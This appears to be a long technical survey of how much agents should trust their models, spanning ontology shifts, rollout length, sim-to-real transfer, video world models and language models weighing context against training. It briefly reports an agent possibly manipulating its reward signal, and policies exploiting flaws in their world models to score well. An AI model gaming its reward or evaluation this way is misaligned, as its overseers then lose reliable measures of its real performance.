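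In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second position to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

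The goal carries over neatly because the agent can sense the end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5, although nobody specified that the middle was half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

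AIXI avoids the problem because its goal is to maximise a reward signal, which it receives whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and an agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc suggests that in practice, programmers could define the goal in one model they understand and have it translated automatically into all the alternatives before they switch the agent on. This works for models listed in advance. If the agent later needs an unlisted model, it has to translate the goal itself, and the people who set the goal may not understand the new model well enough to check the translation.

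## How many steps ahead should a planner trust its model?

A planner's limit on how many steps it predicts ahead depends on how quickly errors grow as the model uses its own predictions as input. This differs from most of the limits on trust so far, which were counted in observations.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model misplaces a robot by 1 millimetre at every step. How far off it ends up depends on what the robot's motion does to an error that is already there. If each step multiplies an existing error by L, the error in millimetres after k steps is

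1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 mm | 4.9 mm | 5 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 mm | 187 mm | 45 m |

L is below 1 for a ball settling into a bowl, because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, because a slight lean soon becomes a fall.

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of world model on simple physical scenes. One model, which predicted each state only from the state just before it, started with a low error that grew exponentially with the number of steps. In a scene with a spinning object, the error fell at later steps, probably because the object eventually came to rest.

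### How a planner exploits errors

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the search tends to select overrated plans.

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's errors about their values are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model overrates the best-looking plan by 2.5 points. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9 points, so searching more plans increases the overestimate. A policy trained inside a model also comes to favor actions the model overrates, though more gradually, because training reinforces whatever the model rewards. Researchers call this model exploitation. Long rollouts create more opportunities for it, because they can carry the policy far from any situation in the model's training data.

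### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed limiting every rollout to k steps and starting each one from a state the agent had really visited. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store what happens.
2. Train a group of seven neural networks, called an ensemble, to predict the next state and reward.
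3. Pick stored states at random and run the current policy inside the model for k steps from each.
4. Improve the policy using these imagined steps.

A 1,000-step task therefore doesn't require a 1,000-step prediction. Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna algorithm used the special case k = 1.

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots, with a physics simulator standing in for the real world. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method that doesn't use a model, did after 3 million.

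### What the theory recommends

The stored states come from an older policy. A larger k gives the current policy more time to reach the states it would visit itself, but the longer rollout also accumulates more model error.

Janner and colleagues put this into a formula with three quantities. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the action choices of the old and current policies. The model error ε_m is the average total variation distance between predicted and real next states, measured where the old policy went. The policy's real reward can fall short of its reward in the rollouts by at most a constant times

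γ^k × ε_π/(1 − γ) + 2ε_π + k × (ε_m + 2ε_π)

An extra step lowers the first term by γ^k × ε_π, which is at most ε_π, and raises the last term by at least 2ε_π. So the bound is always tightest at k = 0, where the planner doesn't use the model at all.

The 2ε_π in the last term comes from a worst-case assumption about how badly the model predicts in places the old policy didn't go. Janner and colleagues measured this instead, by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved apart, but less steeply when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the current policy, the expression to minimise becomes

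γ^k × ε_π/(1 − γ) + k × ε_m′

Now another step helps as long as γ^k × ε_π is larger than ε_m′. Even a single step helps only if ε_m′ is below ε_π. The table shows the best k when γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1.

| Model error ε_m′ | Best rollout length k |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 |

This formula's trust horizon is very sensitive to the measurements used to derive it, and the bound behind it is loose. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. With a model error of 0.05 and the best k of 69, the bound allows a shortfall of about 1,690, so it guarantees nothing. At most, the formula can help compare one length with another.

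Janner and colleagues didn't use the formula to set the rollout length k. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the schedule that worked best kept k at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps and then raised it steadily to 15 by step 100,000. On other tasks, k stayed at 1 or rose to 25. Under the formula, rollouts should get longer as the model improves, but shorter as the policy changes less and ε_π shrinks. The schedule doesn't account for the second effect.

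Keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit on Hopper. The formula doesn't explain this, because with a model error of 0.05, a single step achieves only about 3% of the reduction in the bound that 69 steps would. Imagined data also lets the agent update its policy 20 to 40 times per real step without overfitting to a few real experiences, an advantage the formula leaves out. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC equally frequent updates but no imagined data, it learned only slightly faster than usual.

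They also found that the Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them produced worse policies than training on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. With short rollouts, the policy's rewards in the model closely tracked its real rewards, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate real rewards, so there was little sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

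### Stopping where the model is unsure

A schedule gives every rollout the same length at a given point in training, even though a model may predict well on flat ground and very badly during a fall. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) therefore introduces MACURA, a method that runs each rollout until the model becomes uncertain. MACURA measures uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble differ in their predictions of the next state.

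To set the threshold, MACURA measures the disagreement after the first predicted step of many rollouts and finds the level that 95% of them fall below. It averages this level over all rounds of rollouts so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor. A rollout ends at the first step whose disagreement reaches the threshold, and MACURA discards that step.

MACURA learned considerably faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and a simulated humanoid. Some of this advantage came from the random variation that MACURA, but not MBPO, added to its actions in the real environment. Without that variation, MACURA did much worse on the humanoid.

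The designer still has to choose some limits. Errors that are each below the threshold can add up, so Frauenknecht and colleagues cap every rollout at ten steps. They also tune the scaling factor for each task, because the policy exploits the model if the factor is too high, and learning also becomes unstable if it is too low, probably because the imagined data covers too narrow a range of situations.

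In *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) use a long rollout to generate states and then short ones to train the policy. They argue that a long rollout is better for reaching the states that the current policy would visit, but that a short one is better for calculating how to change the policy, because that calculation passes back through every predicted step and gets noisier as the rollout lengthens.

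If every network in an ensemble has missed the same feature of the world, they can agree on a wrong prediction, and measuring their disagreement won't reveal the error. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, may have found such a gap in DreamerV3, the agent from the earlier experiments on sensor noise. When they made the floor under a simulated walking robot more slippery, the robot's real reward fell from about 650 to 200. They then measured how far each step of the motion departed from constant velocity. This changed with friction in the real physics but stayed flat in the model's rollouts.

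The model received only five observations before each rollout, less than one full stride, which may have been too little to reveal the slippery floor. Schäfer and colleagues also trained a policy on 64-step rollouts instead of the usual 15, and it scored about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard version. That fits their explanation, but they don't claim that the model's failure to account for friction caused the difference, since long rollouts can destabilise training in other ways.

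### The best model at three steps may not be the best at twenty

Engineers often compare models by their error at a single number of steps ahead, which can be misleading. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a world model whose structure is partly based on the physics of energy conservation, and compares its predictions with those of DreamerV3 and another planner, TD-MPC2. The table gives the squared errors on a task in which a jointed arm reaches for a target.

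| Model | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaM-World | 1.28 | 2.36 | 3.68 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.42 |
| DreamerV3 | 10.46 | 14.26 | 18.22 |

HaM-World starts with the lowest error, but by the seventh step TD-MPC2's error is lower. HaM-World had the lowest error on all four tasks at 3 steps, on two at 10 steps and on none at 20. Each model has its own internal description of the scene, so the sizes of their errors are only roughly comparable. The growth rate of each model's error is easier to interpret.

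HaM-World's planner looks six steps ahead, carries out one action, then plans again from what it observes. Because it replans after every action, its poor 20-step predictions matter less. On three of the four tasks, reward fell when the planner looked beyond a limit somewhere between 6 and 14 steps. Looking further ahead also made each decision take three to five times as long.

The training method also affects how far ahead a model predicts accurately. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) trained a model on simulated data from ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. During training, the model predicted from its own earlier predictions. Each of these rollouts stopped once the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold, so the rollouts lengthened as the model improved. The paper compared this method with fixed rollouts of 8 and 32 steps.

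| Practice rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on 8-step rollouts was best at predicting 32 steps ahead and worst at 160. The adaptive version used 72% fewer steps than the one always trained on 32-step rollouts, but the researchers had to choose its threshold, its minimum length of four steps and its maximum of 32.

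### The case for long rollouts

Short rollouts also have a disadvantage. When a rollout stops, the agent has to estimate the reward that would have followed, and this estimate may be less reliable than the model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed set of records and can't try anything in the real environment. Most offline methods are deliberately pessimistic. They penalise unfamiliar actions, and those that use a model usually keep its rollouts short.

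After an H-step rollout, the agent estimates an action's value as the discounted sum of the H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. The agent tends to overestimate that final value because it assumes it will take the action that looks best there, which is often one it has overrated. In training, the agent also uses its own value estimates as targets, so overestimates can compound.

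Suppose the predicted rewards are correct, but choosing the best-looking action adds an excess c to any error b already in the values. Training settles when b = γ^H × (b + c), which gives

b = c × γ^H / (1 − γ^H)

When γ is 0.99, the values end up too high by 99c for one-step rollouts, 19c for five steps and 1.1c for 64 steps.

Ni and colleagues built an agent called NEUBAY that has no penalty for uncertainty and no fixed cap on rollout length. It treats an ensemble of 100 networks as 100 possible worlds and learns a policy that can adapt to whichever one it is in. A rollout stops when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. On most datasets with 1,000-step tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 steps, and on some of them a quarter ran for at least 512.

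Stopping sooner cut the average score on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running from 80.1 to 22.5. In this test, the researchers lowered the threshold so that 10% of the recorded data would have exceeded it. The agent then greatly overestimated its own success, as the argument about final values predicts.

NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. But its average score was below that of the best pessimistic methods, slightly on the walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and far below on mazes (28.8 against 64.9). Ni and colleagues also followed the common practice of tuning some settings for each dataset by testing the policy in the real environment, which someone with only the recorded data couldn't do.

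These results don't directly contradict those for Hopper, because the 200-step rollouts that did badly there had a fixed length, whereas NEUBAY's end early when they reach unfamiliar states. MBPO's agent also keeps acting in the real environment, so it can try an overrated action and learn that it is bad. The best length therefore depends partly on how reliable the agent's estimate is where the rollout stops, and on whether new experience can correct it.

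### Was it the model or the planner?

If a plan fails, either the model or the rule for choosing plans may need repair. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Frontier* that watching the agent fail may never reveal which one does.

Their proof uses a choice among three actions, which can be pictured as doors A, B and C. A robot earns 1 point for getting through a door and nothing if the door is locked. Its model predicts that all three doors are locked. Its planning rule compares only A and B, and chooses A if they look equal. In reality, A is always locked and C is always open.

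The robot tries A every time and fails. If B is always open, the same rule would have chosen B with a correct model, so the model's error caused the whole loss. If B is always locked, a correct model would have made no difference, and the rule caused the loss because it never considers C. If B is open 70% of the time, the model's error accounts for 0.7 of the lost point and the rule for 0.3.

The robot's experience is the same in every case, however many times it tries A, and its model is perfectly accurate about everything it has observed. It has to try B to find out what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues simulated 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in an untried action. They identified the cause 50.25% of the time without testing that action, about as often as by guessing, and every time when they tested it.

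### Acting only when the advantage exceeds the error

An agent can decide whether to act on a particular prediction without settling who was to blame for past failures. The Dual-Frontier rule compares a plan suggested by the model with a reference behaviour, such as what the agent would otherwise have done. The agent adopts the suggestion only if

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the predicted advantage, B is a bound on how far model error could distort it, and ξ allows for the error from estimating S with a limited number of rollouts. If the advantage looks real but B is too large, the agent keeps to the reference behaviour while it gathers evidence about the model.

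Under this rule, trust in the model depends on the decision being made rather than on the model's overall accuracy. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, while a large error about the colour of passing cars may not affect a delivery robot's route.

It can also produce a limit on the number of steps. Suppose the model predicts rewards correctly, each reward is between 0 and 1, and its next-state predictions are always within a total variation distance ε of the truth. With H steps left, the value of one action can then be wrong by at most ½ × H × (H − 1) × ε. The comparison between two actions can be wrong by twice that, so

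B = H × (H − 1) × ε

With ε = 0.01, B is 0.2 for 5 steps, 0.9 for 10 and 3.8 for 20. If estimation error is negligible, an action with a predicted advantage of 1 point passes the test with up to 10 steps left but fails with 11. The model's error and the amount at stake determine this limit, so the horizon doesn't have to be chosen separately. However, ε has to hold in every situation, which is feasible to check in a small simulated world but not on a city street.

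Zhu and colleagues also describe a way to estimate B from past requests whose true errors are known. In its simplest form, an agent with 99 such requests and a 5% risk limit sets B to the 95th smallest error. If new requests are like the old ones, at most 5% of them will have a larger error. But the 5% refers to all requests, including those the agent rejects. An agent that accepts only one suggestion in ten could stay within the limit even if half the suggestions it accepted were harmful.

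The number of observations needed to verify an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so an advantage half as large takes about four times as many. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this growth, and their simulations matched it closely. In small worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% of requests to 0.30%.

### When a language-model agent consults a world model

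Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language-model agents that had to call software tools correctly. An agent proposed a call. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to predict the results of actions, then suggested a revision and predicted its consequences. The researchers compared several rules for deciding whether to accept the revision. The table gives average success over three benchmarks for agents based on two small language models.

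| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always follow it | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Follow it when its confidence is high | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Follow it when its predictions are consistent | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always following the world model was worse on average than having none. Most of the drop came from one benchmark, BFCL v4, where following the model's suggestions cut the Llama agent's success rate from 69.1% to 22.5%. On the other two benchmarks, the same agent did slightly better with the suggestions than without them. A rule that follows the world model only in some cases can beat both always following it and having none, because the agent and the world model often fail on different requests.

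Much of the gain came from the simplest part of the rule, which was to accept any revision with a predicted advantage. The Llama agent averaged 84.6% with only that part, and allowing for both kinds of error added seven points. The error bounds mattered most on BFCL v4, where they raised the score from 65.4% to 78.1%. Without them, the agent did worse than the 69.1% it achieved alone.

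## How should a robot weigh its simulator against real experience?

The Dual-Frontier rule requires a bound on how wrong its model can be, and robot designers rarely have one for a simulator. They still use simulators because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damaging any hardware.

The reality gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is how much a given policy's reward differs between simulation and reality. Either gap can be large while the other is small.

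Most simulators model motors as delivering the commanded force at once, but real motors respond late and their batteries weaken under load. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies a robot hand, also lists slack in the gears and friction that varies with speed among the differences. To save computing time, simulators treat objects as rigid and simplify their shapes, so they often get contact wrong. They also tend to add simple random noise to sensor readings, whereas a real depth camera loses data in patterns, such as along the edges of objects. The test for success can also be wrong, as in an example from *Physical AI* (2026) where a simulator counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

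### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation uses no real data after the designers have built the simulator. Before each practice run, the training program draws the friction, masses, delays or colours at random from a range. If ν is the distribution it draws from and V(π, M) is the total reward of policy π in simulator M, training looks for the policy that maximises

average of V(π, M) over simulators M drawn from ν

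The distribution ν is a prior over simulators, and the designers choose it when they set the ranges.

Suppose a robot can safely cross a floor at any speed, in metres per second, up to twice the floor's coefficient of friction. Its reward is its speed if it gets across and zero if it falls. The real coefficient is 0.50, so the best speed is 1.0. The table shows the speed with the highest average reward if the robot must choose one speed for all floors.

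| Friction range in training | Speed chosen | Simulated floors crossed | On the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 1.1 | 100% | Falls |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.8 | 100% | Crosses at 0.8 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.6 | 60% | Crosses at 0.6 |
| 0.10 to 1.10 | 1.1 | 55% | Falls |

The first range is too narrow to include the real floor. The last includes it, but the robot scores higher on average by going fast on grippy floors, even though it falls on the others. So a wide range doesn't always make the robot cautious. A robot that could feel its feet slipping and slow down in response would do better in every row that includes the real floor.

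In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube and automated the choice of how widely to vary the simulator's parameters. Training started from a single setting, and the program widened a parameter's range whenever the hand did well at the edge of it. On the real hand, the best version completed at least half the moves for a hard scramble in 60% of trials and all of them in 20%.

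### When randomisation transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy trained this way can do well without any real data. They compare its reward over H steps with that of the best policy for the real world. With M candidate simulators, the loss is at most proportional to

D × √(M³ × H × log(M × H))

where D bounds the average time the robot needs to get from any state to any other by a good route. If H becomes 100 times larger, the bound grows only a little more than tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks. No policy can avoid a loss that grows with √H in the worst case.

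Part of the proof shows why a wider range of simulators weakens the guarantee. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of M simulators. The policy with the best average reward then loses at most C on average, but all of that loss could fall in one simulator, where it would be M × C. With 100 simulators and a C of 2, the policy could lose 200 in the one simulator that matches reality. For a continuous range, the corresponding bound divides C by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. If designers widen the range until such simulators are a tenth as common, this part of the bound becomes ten times as large.

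The result depends on three conditions: one of the simulators matches the real world, the robot can recover from any situation, and the policy has a memory it can use to work out which simulator it seems to be in. If the robot can get permanently stuck, the loss can grow in proportion to H. The first condition is demanding, because simulators that vary only the friction of a rigid floor will never match a real floor that bends.

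*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a version of domain randomization that fits ν, the distribution over simulators, to recordings from the real system before training starts. Training then uses plausible simulators more often but still includes some variety.

### Correcting the robot or the simulator

The following methods let real data correct more than randomisation does.

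| Method | What it measures on the real robot | What it updates | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adaptation | Recent commands and movements | An estimate of current conditions | The simulator and all network weights |
| System identification | Recorded movements | The simulator's parameters, then the policy | The simulator's equations |
| Learned correction | Differences between real and simulated movements | A network added to the simulator, then the policy | The original simulator underneath |

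Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, is a well-known form of online adaptation. In simulation, one network condenses the true friction, load and motor strength into eight numbers, which the walking policy takes as input. A real robot can't look these values up, so a second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of commands and joint movements. If the floor becomes slippery, the estimate changes and so does the gait. On a real four-legged robot, RMA got down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials and across piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although its training had included no stairs. Because the estimate uses only that half second of data, the robot adapts quickly but builds no lasting knowledge of its surroundings.

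In system identification, engineers replay the real robot's commands in the simulator and adjust friction, masses and delays until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. They usually measure the mismatch as the average squared distance between the simulated and real states. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, system identification has repeatedly proved crucial for robots that fly, walk and handle objects. It may not work when the simulator's equations are wrong, for example when they treat a soft gripper as rigid. Effects that the equations leave out can also distort the fitted parameters. If a weak battery slows the robot's legs, the fitted friction may come out too high.

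A simulator's most accurate parameters aren't always the most useful. Aljalbout and colleagues describe experiments in which engineers got better results by choosing parameters based on how well the robot performed with them than by using the most probable values. In another study, a model that was accurate mainly where rewards are high led to better control than one trained to be equally accurate everywhere.

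Learned corrections can deal with errors in the equations. Some networks adjust the simulator's predicted states, while others adjust the commands that go into it. ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, does the latter in four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation to imitate recorded human movements.
2. Run it on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Train a network to alter the simulated robot's commands until its movements match the recording.
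4. Retrain the policy in the corrected simulator, then run it on the real robot without the correction.

ASAP corrected only the four ankle joints in its real-robot tests to limit the data needed, and the robot followed the intended movements more closely than before. Swift, a racing drone whose developers had fitted corrections to its real flights, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in work published in 2023. A correction is reliable only in conditions similar to those it was fitted in, so one fitted on a dry floor may be wrong on a wet one.

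### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Designers can also leave the simulator's errors alone and train the policy on simulated and real data together. In the studies below, policies learn by imitating demonstrations. If a share w of the training examples is real, training minimises

w × error on real demonstrations + (1 − w) × error on simulated demonstrations

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues tested adding simulated demonstrations to real ones on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. This raised average success on the real robots from 45.3% to 83.2%. In a cup-moving task with 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, a training mix with 1% real examples worked best, with 95% success. Cutting the real share to 0.5% or 0.1% lowered success, to as little as 60%.

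In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), Wei, Agarwal and colleagues varied the amount of real data in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The table gives successes in 20 real trials.

| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best mix with simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | No measurable gain |

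Training only on simulated data worked much worse than including even a small share of real data. Wei and colleagues also argue that the share of real data should grow as more becomes available, because the policy is then less likely to overfit to a few demonstrations.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, turned this idea into a rule. With N real and M simulated demonstrations, the designer should search for the best real share between

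N/(N + M) and √(N/M)

At the lower limit, every demonstration counts equally. At the upper limit, each real one counts roughly √(M/N) times as much as a simulated one, or about eight times as much with 50 real and 3,000 simulated. The upper limit differs when there are at most five simulated demonstrations per real one, as in the last row below.

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Recommended real share |
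|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% to 6% |
| 50 | 500 | 9% to 32% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% to 67% |

Lei and colleagues tested these three cases using a second simulator in place of the real world, and the best share was always within the range. For the cup task, the rule would suggest 2% to 14%, slightly above the 1% that worked best. They derived the lower limit from how training weights each example, but based the upper one on their judgement that real data should count for more without crowding out the rest. They advise raising both limits if the simulator is very unlike the real world, but give no formula for how much.

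Lei and colleagues tested a real robot using 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 25 of 90 trials when trained on the real data alone, and in 46 of 90 when trained on the best mix of real and simulated data for each task. The second result is somewhat inflated because they picked the best of three mixes using the same trials. In their simulated tests, mixing the data also worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards, with success rates of 93% against 77% on one task and 50% against 22% on another.

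A policy trained on both simulated and real data has to tell them apart. When Wei and colleagues made simulated and real images look identical but left the physics different, performance fell slightly. Adding a label that identified each example's source restored performance. The policy seems to act mainly on data from the world it is in and to use the other data to fill gaps.

They also measured how much each kind of data is worth, again with a second simulator in place of reality. With S simulated and T target demonstrations, the squared error in predicted movements was roughly proportional to

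S^−0.285 × T^−0.587

The proportional effect of one more demonstration is the exponent for its type, simulated or target, divided by the number of that type the policy already has. With 2,000 simulated and 50 target demonstrations, one more target demonstration helps as much as about 82 simulated ones. With 150 target demonstrations instead of 50, it helps as much as about 27, so no fixed ratio can hold as real data accumulates. These figures apply only to this pushing task.

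Adding more simulated data often keeps helping. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), going from equal amounts of real and simulated data to five times as much simulated as real raised one policy's success on a hard task from 50% to 70%, though another policy never succeeded at that task with any mix. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), mixing the two hurt performance on one task. A humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 55% of trials, less often than with 800 simulated demonstrations alone, possibly because the real and simulated images still differed too much. *TUCO* (2026) reports that the choice of simulated demonstrations matters as well as their number, since many are redundant or show strategies that suit only the simulator.

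### When the simulator is wrong in only a few places

A simulator can be right almost everywhere and still do little to reduce the real experience a robot needs. Jiang (2018) proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that even if a simulator is wrong about only one action in one state, a robot that doesn't know which one may need a number of real attempts that grows with the total number of states.

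For example, a robot might be in a building with 1,000 levers where one opens the exit, but its simulator predicts that none do. The simulator is right about 999 levers, yet the robot has to try about 500 on average to find the one that works. If the simulator had instead wrongly predicted that a particular lever opens the exit, the robot would have pulled it and corrected the simulator after one attempt.

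Jiang also gives conditions that exclude such hard cases, and two algorithms for which, under those conditions, the amount of real data needed doesn't depend on the number of states and actions. So how much real experience a robot needs depends on both the size of the reality gap and whether the robot's plans will take it to the places where the simulator is wrong.

A simulator can help a robot collect useful real data even if the solution it learned there fails in reality. Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) that learning to explore is often easier than learning the task. They therefore train a set of policies in the simulator to reach many different situations, then use those policies to collect real data. They prove that under certain conditions this works even when the simulator is too inaccurate for direct transfer.

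Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right turns to reach a door, and the door's handle turns the opposite way from the one in the simulator. The policy learned in the simulator reaches the door but never opens it. A robot that explored at random would reach the door about once in a million attempts. A robot that trusted the simulator about the route and overrode it only about the handle could open the door after a few tries.

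### Learned video worlds as test tracks

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-built simulators with video world models, networks that generate what a robot's cameras would see after each action. A policy can act on the generated images as if they were real, and a person or another network then judges from the video whether the policy succeeded. Developers can use these trials to compare policies or train them.

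The usual measure of a test like this is the correlation between success rates in the generated world and in reality, where 1 means the two rates rise and fall exactly together. The table gives results from *PlayWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose model is called HF-WM.

| World model | What the researchers compared | Correlation with real success |
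|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | Policies with 20 real trials each | 0.88 |
| ProWorld | 12 pairs of a policy and a task | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | The same 12 pairs | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | The same 12 pairs | 0.33 |
| HF-WM | Six policies in 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

HF-WM's test was easier than ProWorld's because HF-WM received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so errors in the video couldn't change the policy's next action. In ProWorld's test, the policy reacted to the generated images, so errors could build up over a long rollout.

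A high correlation also doesn't mean that the success rates themselves are right. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would score about 19%. Without examples of failure in the training data, it would score about 26%. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same bias toward overestimating success when it compared world models with a conventional simulator. The older models tended to show a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Training a model to predict the results of different actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look easier than they were.

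Faster generation can make the scores less reliable. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) cut the number of steps used to generate each image from ten to two. For models trained only to reproduce images, the correlation between scores and real success across three policies fell by 0.30 to 0.36, and the models no longer ranked the policies correctly. Models that were also trained to predict changes in their internal description of the scene still ranked the policies correctly.

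Policies trained inside these models have improved less in reality than in simulation. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies in seven video world models and tested them in a conventional simulator. The best results were 75% on one task and 71% on another, up from 44% and 55% before this training. Policies trained in the test simulator itself reached 87% and 79%. On a real robot, policies from two of the world models completed 25% and 30% of the stages of a bottle-lifting task, compared with 10% without the extra training.

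Jin and colleagues also used world models to plan actions and to generate training data. Several of the models had success rates at or near zero on real tasks. Success in simulation was only weakly related to success in reality, although 10 to 20 real trials per condition are too few to measure this precisely. Commercial video generators produced the best-looking video, but models built for robots were more than three times as accurate about how things moved.

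A world model's score can still reduce the number of real trials a designer needs. If the score's root-mean-square error is 7 percentage points and the policy's true success rate is near 50%, the score, used as a prior, counts as much as about 51 real trials (0.25/0.07²). With an error of 13 points, it counts as much as only about 15.

That weight applies only to policies like the ones used to measure the error. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model may misrank a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Policies trained inside a model tend to exploit its flaws, so a high score from the same model is weak evidence that they will work on a real robot.

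## When do language models let new evidence override their training?

Most of a language model's expectations about the world come from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later evidence can reach it through its context, the text it processes before it answers. Developers can also change the model's weights through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, or fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples.

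### A document that contradicts the model

To test whether new evidence overrides a model's training, experimenters ask a factual question and record the answer, then ask again with a false statement before the question and count how often the model adopts it. Results have varied widely. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

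Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that experiments like these have mixed up different situations. If a model sees only a document, the document's quality matters most, but if the model has already stated its own answer, the main factor is how well it knows the fact. An instruction about which source to trust can outweigh both. The table shows how often five models adopted a false one-sentence statement, mostly about who directed or wrote something. The first two result columns use about 450 questions and the last uses 100.

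| Model | Statement alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

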